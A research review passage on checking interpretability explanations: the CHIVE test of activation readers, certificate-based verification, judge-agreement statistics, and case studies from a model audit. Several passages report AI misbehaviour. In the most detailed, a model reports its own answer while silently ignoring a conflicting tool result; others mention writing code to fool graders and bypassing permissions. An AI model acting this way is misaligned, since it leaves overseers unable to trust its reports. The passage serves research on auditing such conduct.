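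The researchers relied only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the agent's explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. For the parameter names, the change was about 83 points (87% − 3%, calculated before rounding), so the claim is true. The false claims were also plausible, since the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

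A predictor model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to one tool for reading the target's activations. Depending on the condition, it could query an activation oracle, get NLA readings at up to 32 tokens per call, or see the 15 strongest sparse autoencoder features, with their labels, at each of up to 32 tokens. The predictor could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would have let it run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

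None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for both target models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tokens and tool calls, rewrote the instructions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the use of each tool, but none of this helped.

The predictor did use the tools. According to one NLA reading of the `randomNum` case, the model was probably generating a number between min and max, which helped the predictor attribute the behaviour to the names. But other readings missed the relevant fact or pointed to the wrong one, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The readings nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A judge model found an explicit causal statement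 in the NLA readings for only 0.6% of the true claims.

CHIVE measures what a tool adds for a capable reader of transcripts. A true reading can fail this test if it only repeats what the transcript already shows, so the score can't be used to estimate what share of readings are false. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

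Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in auditing games because planting a behaviour leaves traces, which let an auditor look for a concept that appears in the readings but not in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so it doesn't stand out.

They also used the experiments as training data, teaching two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even on types of prompt they had not trained on, and came close to Opus 4.8's accuracy. In a separate comparison of two small models, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own after training on the same data, so the improvement apparently did not come from special access to their own internals. Models trained to write free-form explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations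 often included confident, specific predictions that were wrong.

### What CHIVE means for audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. They argue that an unprompted reading can suggest something nobody would have thought to ask an oracle about. CHIVE does not test this directly, because it gives the predictor a ready-made hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked at the four published case studies in which an NLA had suggested a cause, and report that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample. Each correct guess may also be one of many plausible ones, so an NLA could still help a researcher decide which to pursue first.

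In a blog post, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons their result may not apply to safety audits, where Anthropic uses the same kinds of tools. Most of the behaviours that CHIVE found were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story. Auditors are often interested in more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more clearly. Auditors also tend to report readings that are unusually specific or surprising, and these may be more informative than average.

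Audits also often make claims about what a model believed rather than what would have changed its behaviour. A reading might indicate that a model knew it was concealing something, which could be useful to learn even if that knowledge didn't affect its behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that such claims often imply that the belief did affect behaviour. If a reading shows that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. The reading may also come from after the model acted, in which case it may represent past deception rather than an intention to deceive.

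Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on activation readers as suggestive evidence only, and testing them where possible by changing the prompt or the activations. Clean tests are often hard to design. For example, an auditor could tell the model that the bypass was forbidden and see whether it still happened, but the new sentence might also lead the model to treat the prompt as a test. They also suggest that audit reports separate what a tool revealed from what was already visible in the transcript. Most published case studies don't do this, so readers can't tell how much the tool added.

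## Is an explanation easier to check than to find?

An activation reader gives no evidence for its claims, so anyone who doubts one has to design an experiment from scratch. An explainer could instead provide evidence with each explanation, in a form that makes the explanation much easier to check than it was to find.

The factors of a number can be easier to check than to find. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. No publicly known method lets ordinary computers factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in any practical amount of time, but a laptop can multiply its two factors almost instantly. The check also doesn't depend on who found the factors or whether that person is honest, because a wrong pair multiplies to a different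 number.

Some researchers want to check interpretations in the same way. The explainer could be as large and opaque as necessary, but it would submit each explanation with a certificate, which is extra information that makes the explanation easy to check. A small program would then accept or reject the explanation. If people can fully understand that program, they don't need another judge to check it, which ends the regress.

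### Proofs that come with programs

The design comes from computer security. An operating system may need to run a program from a stranger. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) proposed that the stranger also supply a proof that the program is safe. The system's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. A validator works out from the program's instructions what the stranger has to prove, and checks the proof. A program that has been tampered with normally fails validation, and if it passes, it is still safe. The owner has to trust only the validator and the policy. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002), the trusted part of such a system had fewer than 2,700 lines of code, including the policy and the logic of the proofs.

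Proof assistants, which check mathematical proofs by computer, have a similar design. People or AI systems can find a proof however they like, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. But even a kernel can have bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026), a widely used proof assistant, describe one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. An independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had another, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single invalid proof could exploit both. A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

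An explainer trained to get past a checker might find such bugs too. However, engineers can permanently fix a bug in a short program, but not the blind spots of a judge model. They can also run several kernels written by different people, because a disagreement between them reveals a bug, according to a presentation from Lean. And they can verify the kernel itself. Carneiro (2026) proved parts of Lean's kernel correct in *Lean4Lean* and found a bug in the process.

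### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closest to applying this design to explanations of a neural network. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of all possible inputs right.

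The researchers then worked out how the models did it. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. With the input 5, 20, 41, 30, it attends to 41 roughly 800,000 times as much as to 30, so it outputs 41.

They used this explanation to prove statements of the form

accuracy over all inputs ≥ *C*(weights)

Here *C* is a program that calculates a number from the model's weights. People have to prove only once for each version of *C* that this number never exceeds the true accuracy of any model with this architecture. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a verifier that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. If the verifier is sound, the bound is true even when the explanation is bad, though it may be as weak as "accuracy is at least 0%".

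No explanation is needed for a brute-force proof, which runs the model on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. Understanding the model shortens the proof because *C* can then skip most of the cases. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to run *C*:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ ≈ 141 trillion | 99.9% |
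| Cubic | 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one of the mathematical refinements | 2²¹ ≈ 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof relies on an attention head taking a weighted average of what it copies. This means that a model that is correct on 5, 5, 41, 30 and 20, 20, 41, 30, and on a few similar sequences, must also be correct on 5, 20, 41, 30. *C* therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

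The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on which number comes last. *C* uses the worst case for numbers well below the maximum instead of checking each one. This saves a lot of computation, but the guarantee is weaker because the worst cases for different parts of the model may never occur together.

When researchers test an explanation by experiment, they often replace everything it leaves out with zeros or averages. A proof has to use the values that would hurt the model's performance most, or the result might not hold for every input. Gross and colleagues call this worst-case replacement *pessimal ablation*.

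The guarantees also provide some information about the quality of an explanation. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better, so a checker could rank competing explanations by the bounds they lead to, without a judge model. But the relationship was loose, people designed all 102 proof strategies, and the task was very simple.

### Why small errors become large

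Even the cubic proof guarantees only 95.3% accuracy, which allows for about 787,000 wrong answers, while the average model gives about 13,000. This gap is much wider in larger models, because a proof has to assume that the errors in an explanation combine in the worst possible way.

In the four-number models, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Gross and colleagues could replace the product with a simple approximation with little error. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. The real errors have no particular pattern and don't build up this way, but they can't use that in the proof because nobody has a short explanation of why it happens.

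*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how the bound grows from one layer to the next:

*ε*ₗ = *K*ₗ × *ε*ₗ₋₁ + *t*ₗ

The bound on the error after layer *l* is *ε*ₗ, *K*ₗ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and *t*ₗ is the error the explanation adds at that layer. Suppose every layer can double a difference and the explanation adds an error of only 0.01 at each one. The bound is then about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty.

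The paper also addresses the need for people to write a proof strategy by hand for each model and task. It shows how, in principle, to turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with a single set of features. An AI system could then supply the crosscoder, and a program could calculate what it guarantees about the model.

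In practice, the guarantees for a whole model still rule nothing out. The paper's main experiments used a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters, and the researchers obtained a meaningful bound only for a single MLP layer. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Reducing these overlaps would make proofs easier, so the researchers trained a crosscoder with a penalty for them. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the layer they examined preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without it.

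### Certified circuits

A checker can also compare a circuit directly with the model it is supposed to explain. Researchers usually do this on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead put the circuit and the full network side by side, gave both the same input *z*, and used an existing program for verifying neural networks to prove that

‖circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ* for every *z* in a region

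The region might contain the infinitely many images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. To find a small circuit, their algorithm starts with the whole network, tries removing one component at a time, and makes a removal permanent only if the proof still succeeds.

Hadad and colleagues tested this on four image tasks, including recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs. Circuits chosen by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout the region only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the task. The certified circuits always did, and were only slightly larger. But on one task, finding a certified circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. The networks were small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

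A certified circuit may not be the only one that matches the network. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals *x*₂. One of its components computes *x*₂ directly. A second computes *x*₁, and a third computes whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, which together are enough to recover *x*₂. The first component alone is a circuit that matches the network on every input, and so are the second and third together. An explainer could submit either circuit with a valid certificate, but the certificate would not show that the network gets its answer that way.

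### When can a replacement network be certified?

Researchers studying language models often explain a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, instead of the original model, as in the Dallas experiment. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how reliable such replacements remain when someone rewords the input. In one example, a request activated features for cultivating a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the strongest features were about workplace culture. An auditor relying on the features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

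The researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, and measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only eight or nine of the 20 features remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.05, or about two features. GPT-2's transcoder was more stable, with overlaps of 0.70 and 0.38.

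Some of these changes may accurately reflect changes in the underlying model's processing. The model predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym rewordings, so its internal processing must have changed in those cases. A replacement could also be stable without being accurate, for example if it always showed the same harmless features.

Ladner and Althoff therefore certify a replacement at a given layer only if its output stays within *δ* of the original's for every activation in a set built from reworded inputs. Someone still has to decide how small *δ* must be. At layer 1 of GPT-2, they could prove that the sparse autoencoder's error was typically below 1 in every coordinate, but rewording a sentence can change the model's own activations by that much. Later layers were worse, and they doubt that the features there can be meaningfully interpreted. They also found actual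 inputs with large errors, so weaknesses in the verifier don't fully explain the results.

Training the sparse autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proven error by about 90% at layer 6. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be guaranteed to survive rewording, possibly because GPT-2 itself is so sensitive to wording.

No one has yet certified a replacement for a whole language model. To combine the guarantees for separate layers, researchers would have to prove that every possible output of one block lies inside the set certified for the next. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the set at layer 6 would have to be about five times larger. The design has worked better for Ladner and Althoff's own proofs. AI tools wrote formal versions of them, and Lean checked those versions.

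### Checking by intervention

Weaker checks test an explanation's predictions in experiments, without guaranteeing that it holds for all inputs. One of these is *causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. It replaces activations inside the model in ways that should not matter if the explanation is right. For instance, if certain features in the Dallas example carry only the name of the state, then replacing their activations with those from a question about Houston should leave the answer unchanged, since both cities are in Texas. The method makes many such swaps at random, wherever the explanation implies they are harmless, and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop means that the explanation missed something.

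*Causal abstraction* also tests changes that should alter the network's answer. The explainer writes its explanation as a small program with variables such as "city", "state" and "capital", and specifies which part of the network corresponds to each. The checker then replaces the activations for one variable with those from another question, much as the researchers replaced Texas with California in the Dallas experiment, and compares the network's new answer with the program's prediction. The score is the share of these swaps, called interchange interventions, that have the predicted effect.

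A simple script can run both tests, but false or empty explanations can pass them. In causal scrubbing, an explanation gets a perfect score if it treats every difference between inputs as relevant, because it then allows no swaps. An explanation can also pass despite omitting two components if their effects happen to cancel out on average. In causal abstraction, if the rule that matches variables to activations is complicated enough, it can do the computation itself, and almost any program will seem to fit the network. The checker therefore has to limit what explainers may submit, for example by allowing only simple matching rules.

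He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many interventions such a test needs. Suppose an explainer claims that copying the activations of three attention heads changes the answer as predicted more than 90% of the time. If the true rate is *p*, each trial provides on average at most this much evidence against the best alternative in which the claim is false:

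*D* = *p* ln(*p*/0.9) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/0.1)

To establish the claim with at most a 5% chance of error, a checker needs on average at least ln(20)/*D* trials. That is about 82 trials if the true rate is 97% and about 1,260 if it is 92%. In audits of a small recurrent network and of GPT-2 models, He and colleagues' tests used 3.5 to 19 times the theoretical minimum. *D* is zero when the experiment can't distinguish the claimed mechanism from an alternative, and then no number of trials is enough. This happens, for example, when two networks always give the same outputs and the checker sees only the outputs.

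He and colleagues also tried the method on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They recorded their claims about circuits in advance, along with the resources they expected to need to test each one, and certified 220 of 223. For 89%, the resources needed were within the predicted range. This is the most practical of the formal results so far, because it works on ordinary language models. But it certifies only that certain components carry a piece of information on the kind of prompt tested, which is much less than a full account of what they do.

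The method works well for such claims because the explainer can name the components, much as it could name a factor, and the checker only has to test those. It is harder to show that no smaller set would be enough. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. He et al. found that no single head or pair was enough for the "John gave a drink to" task, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads. In each of five models with the same architecture but different random starting weights, one pair was enough. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate, so an explanation that is right about one model can be wrong about another that performs about as well.

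### Letting a weaker judge decide

Explanations too informal to turn into a program or a set of swaps might still be checked through *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two strong models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Each can point to the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge may need to examine only that step. In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle some questions whose answers would take too long to check in full.

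For example, one model might cite 900 experimental results to support its claim that a circuit of 64 heads does what an explainer's report describes. If its opponent replies that result 412 is wrong, the judge can settle the dispute by rerunning that one experiment, without having to read the other 899 results.

*Prover–verifier training* builds the contest into training. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to write solutions to school maths problems and a smaller model to check them. The strong model had to write either correct solutions that the checker would accept or wrong solutions that would fool it. The checker became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure found the correct solutions easier to check.

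Neither method gives the kind of guarantee a proof does. A debate works only if the opponent finds the mistake, and two explainers trained on similar data may both miss it. A bad argument can also persuade the judge when the dispute is about something the judge can't measure. In school maths, researchers know the right answers and can use them in training. For explanations of neural networks, they would have to start with testbeds, then hope that the judge's skill carries over to models that nobody understands.

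### One claim about pathogens

Checking stops being easy for some of the claims that matter most in an audit. Suppose an explainer is asked about a model that people use to answer biology questions, and reports:

"The model is processing a request about growing a pathogen only if feature P is active."

If feature P is active on one request, an auditor can suppress it there and see the effect in minutes. But the claim is about every request. A sentence with ten words that each have five synonyms has 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. Ladner and Althoff avoid checking them one by one by enclosing them all in a region and trying to prove the result for the whole region. The proof may fail because the region also contains combinations of numbers that no sentence would produce. The region also leaves out requests that express the same idea in a completely different way.

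Refuting the claim is much easier, because a single pathogen request that doesn't activate feature P is enough. Similarly, one multiplication (83 × 97) proves that 8,051 isn't prime, but proving that 8,053 is prime takes more than a multiplication. Mathematicians can still write short proofs that a number is prime because they understand the structure of prime numbers. Gross and colleagues' cubic proof similarly uses the structure of an attention head to cover millions of inputs at once. Nobody has found enough structure in large language models to do this for them.

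The claim also implies that when feature P is inactive, no other part of the model is processing information about pathogens. Certifying the replacement network would not establish this. Ladner and Althoff point out that a faithful replacement can still have no feature for something unsafe. The information could also be in the small error that *δ* allows. They suggest that an error that stays large despite further training may be a sign of missing features. But a small error doesn't prove that no important feature is missing.

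Safety researchers would like to make even broader claims of this kind, such as that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) judges that proving anything comparable about a large model is far beyond current methods. The newer results on circuits and single layers don't change that.

Even if researchers solved both problems, the formal statement would still not mention pathogens. It would state that two lists of numbers never differ by more than *δ*. The checker never uses the English label for feature P. If feature P is active for bacteria but not for viruses, the label is wrong and the certificate is still valid. Other certificates leave a similar gap:

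| What the checker has established | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| The model gets at least 95.3% of all four-number inputs right | The model works by attending to the largest number and copying it |
| The circuit's output stays close to the network's for images near this one | This circuit is how the network recognises traffic signs |
| The replacement stays close to the original at this layer for these rewordings | The request has nothing to do with pathogens |

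Proof-carrying code has this limitation too. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* counts the formal definition of safety as part of what users must trust, because a program can satisfy a badly written policy and still be unsafe. Engineers can at least write down exactly which parts of memory a program may read, but nobody has an equally exact definition of "a request about growing a pathogen". Someone still has to check that label like any other feature label, and a proof about the replacement network doesn't make that easier.

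## Does agreement between methods show that an explanation is right?

No single check settles whether an explanation is right, so researchers often try a second method and report that it agrees with the first. The DECODE tool, for example, shows users whether three explainers gave a feature similar labels. Philosophers of science call a result *robust* when several independent methods lead to it, and they have studied when robustness is a good reason to believe a result.

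### Perrin's thirteen estimates

In *Les Atomes* (1913), the physicist Jean Perrin listed thirteen estimates of Avogadro's number, which is roughly the number of molecules in 18 grams of water. The estimates came from very different phenomena, including the jostling of tiny grains in a liquid, the blue of the sky, the viscosity of gases and radioactive decay. All of them fell between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. Flaws peculiar to each method would probably not have produced such similar figures. The agreement helped convince scientists who had doubted that atoms exist.

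Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes showed small dense bodies in blood platelets, which might have been artefacts of the instrument. Fluorescence microscopes, which rely on different physics, showed the same bodies in the same places. Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes produced identical artefacts.

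William Wimsatt argued in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) that agreement between methods supports a conclusion only if the methods are independent, meaning that they don't fail for the same reasons. One of his examples is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals. About a dozen mathematical models had all implied that group selection is weak. The biologist Michael Wade then showed that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made it look weak. Wimsatt called such agreement *pseudo-robustness*.

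Perrin's list may contain a mild case of this. His four estimates from grains in a liquid were all between 6.5 and 6.9 × 10²³. They agreed well but were all too high, possibly because the experiments used similar suspensions. Their agreement with the estimates from radioactivity was better evidence than their agreement with each other.

### How much does a second judge add?

Suppose an explanation has an 80% chance of being right before anyone checks it. A judge model accepts 95% of right explanations and 30% of wrong ones. If the judge accepts this one, the probability that it is right becomes

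(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 0.93

Now suppose a second judge with the same error rates also accepts it. If the judges' errors are independent, the probability rises to

(0.8 × 0.95²) / (0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.30²) = 0.722 / 0.740 ≈ 0.98

But if the second judge errs on exactly the same items as the first, it was certain to agree, so the probability stays at 0.93.

Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 15% of wrong explanations fool every judge, perhaps because they fit all the passages that the judges see. The judges' other errors are independent, and each judge still accepts 30% of wrong explanations overall. The probability that a unanimously accepted explanation is right is then:

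| Judges, all accepting | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 10 | more than 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

When judges share some errors, acceptance by ten judges is slightly weaker evidence than acceptance by three. Each extra judge has a small chance of rejecting a right explanation, but every judge accepts the misleading 15%.

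Researchers also have to count the judges that disagreed. Suppose a researcher asks five judges with independent errors and mentions only the ones that accepted the explanation. At least two of the five would accept a wrong explanation 47% of the time. A reader who knows only that at least two of the five accepted an explanation should put the probability that it is right at about 0.89, not 0.98.

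### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The overall rate of agreement between two judges doesn't show whether their errors are independent, because most of the agreement between good judges comes from both being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models only on the questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

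Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong option can mislead unrelated models. But models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, which suggests that how developers build a model matters too. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers took company and architecture into account. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

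Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers. Their measure builds on a formula for how much two models' errors overlap beyond chance:

*k* = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy would overlap on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they actually overlap on 91%, *k* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this formula by treating different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probabilities that models assign to each option.

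Researchers had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 other models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). A judge from another company may therefore not be enough, because it could still make similar mistakes.

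Both studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and neither tested models on judging interpretations, so they don't show how often judges of feature labels make the same errors. Those judges could share more errors than models answering exam questions do, because they have not only learned from similar data but also often see the same passages.

Other interpretability methods can also fail together. Sparse autoencoders can produce plausible results for random networks, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar failures of circuit discovery and causal abstraction. Researchers who find that two methods agree could therefore run both on a randomised copy of the model. If the methods agree about as often on the copy, their agreement on the original is poor evidence that the model learned the mechanism.

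### Can similar models interpret each other?

Similarity between models might also be useful, since a weaker model that represents concepts in much the same way as a stronger one could in principle interpret the stronger model's activations. Developers may have more reason to trust the weaker model, because they have tested it for longer and it is less capable of deceiving them.

Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in a few studies, more powerful models seemed to have more similar representations than weaker ones. These findings are part of the background to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, dispute this hypothesis and have developed a way to correct for a bias in measures of similarity. One of them, Gröger, says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the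 world?* that models can still differ significantly in how they represent the world globally.

A small test by a newcomer to the field, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, suggests similarity between small models is still too weak for this purpose. It compared models with one to three billion parameters from four families and found that activations were four to nine times more similar within a family than between families. Simple mathematical maps from one family's activations to another's worked better than chance, but not well enough for detailed auditing.

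A model from the target's own family may therefore be the best at interpreting its activations, but it is also the most likely to miss the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues suggest that models may make similar mistakes partly because their representations are similar. In another experiment by Goel and colleagues, strong models trained on labels from weaker ones improved more on tasks where the two models' answers differed more. A second opinion is also most useful when it comes from a competent model that differs from the first.

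### The tool that returned 492

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper on natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in prose, includes several cases in which a second source supported an NLA's reading. One comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code-running tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

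According to the NLA readings, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. The readings mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

They then made an attribution graph, like the one for the Dallas question. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, before the tool returned anything. The graph also corrected a detail by showing that the model drew on both its early answer and the tool's result, but more strongly on the early answer.

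The two methods are fairly independent. The graph uses features from a sparse autoencoder, so an NLA's tendency to produce false details could not have made the "ends in 91" feature active. But the researchers made the graph after reading the NLA's account, so they knew what to look for. Someone who had seen only the transcript might also have guessed that the model calculated the answer itself, since 491 had to come from somewhere. The graph adds evidence of when the calculation happened, which the transcript doesn't contain.

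The graph supports only the claim about the early calculation. An auditor would probably care more about whether the model meant to deceive the user. To judge that, the researchers relied on where the word "deception" appeared in the NLA's readings.

### Answers in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another foreign language. In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA readings referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different foreign language, the readings mentioned that language well before the model began to use it and hardly ever mentioned others.

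According to the readings, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was not English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response mistakenly left in the original language. They later found training data that matched this description.

Finding this error in the training data is stronger corroboration than the attribution graph, because the contents of a training set don't depend on the model's activations or on any explainer. The prediction was also specific enough to fail. If the NLA had invented the fixation, we would have had little reason to expect this particular error.

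The data supports the explanation of where the behaviour came from better than it supports the explanation of what the model represented about the user. The model could have learned from faulty examples to switch languages in response to certain cues without representing anyone's native language. To confirm that the examples caused the behaviour, researchers would also need to retrain the model without them.

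### Testing a reading by editing it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to change the model's behaviour. In one test, they used the couplet mentioned earlier, for which a reading indicated a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the reading. The NLA's reconstructor turned the original and edited readings into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, with the model typically ending the line in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

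The reconstructor is not an independent check on the reading, because it was trained together with the verbaliser that wrote the reading. But the rhyme came from the target model, not from either of them. The edit might still have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's reading and used the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not inserted an odd number. This suggests that the reading captured something about the reward that affected the answer. However, the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

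### Agreement on the theme but not the details

Despite their false details, NLA readings generally agreed well with sparse autoencoder features. This is possible because features tend to stand for broad concepts. In the earlier example about Korean historical records, a feature for Korean history would have fitted the reading whether or not the passage contained the chronicle the NLA named, so it could support the reading's theme but not that detail.

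The NLA is also not fully independent of other language models, because its warm start used descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. If a Claude model later reads a transcript and reaches the same view as the NLA, the agreement could partly reflect what Claude models expect language models to think about.

### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

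If sparse autoencoders found the features that a model really uses, training one twice should produce the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training autoencoders on the same model and data, in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights, differed.

Features have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other. They measured how similar the paired directions were on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A feature counted as shared if its similarity to the same counterpart was at least 0.7 in both the input and output weights of the autoencoders.

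Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller ones trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Older types of autoencoder were more stable, and longer training increased the overlap, but increasing the number of features reduced it.

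Features that appeared with more seeds had better labels on average, but some that appeared with only one seed also had high-scoring labels. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. So a label can describe its feature well even if a second training run would not produce that feature. An auditor who finds no feature for deception in one dictionary might find one in another.

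*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a more reassuring explanation of the instability. Across several models and types of autoencoder, the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

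Different autoencoders can also represent the same structure with different directions. Suppose training with one seed gives the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and training with another gives (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in the second set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the first, so none would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's threshold. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in an artificial model with known features, where autoencoders recovered the right subspace but divided it differently depending on the seed.

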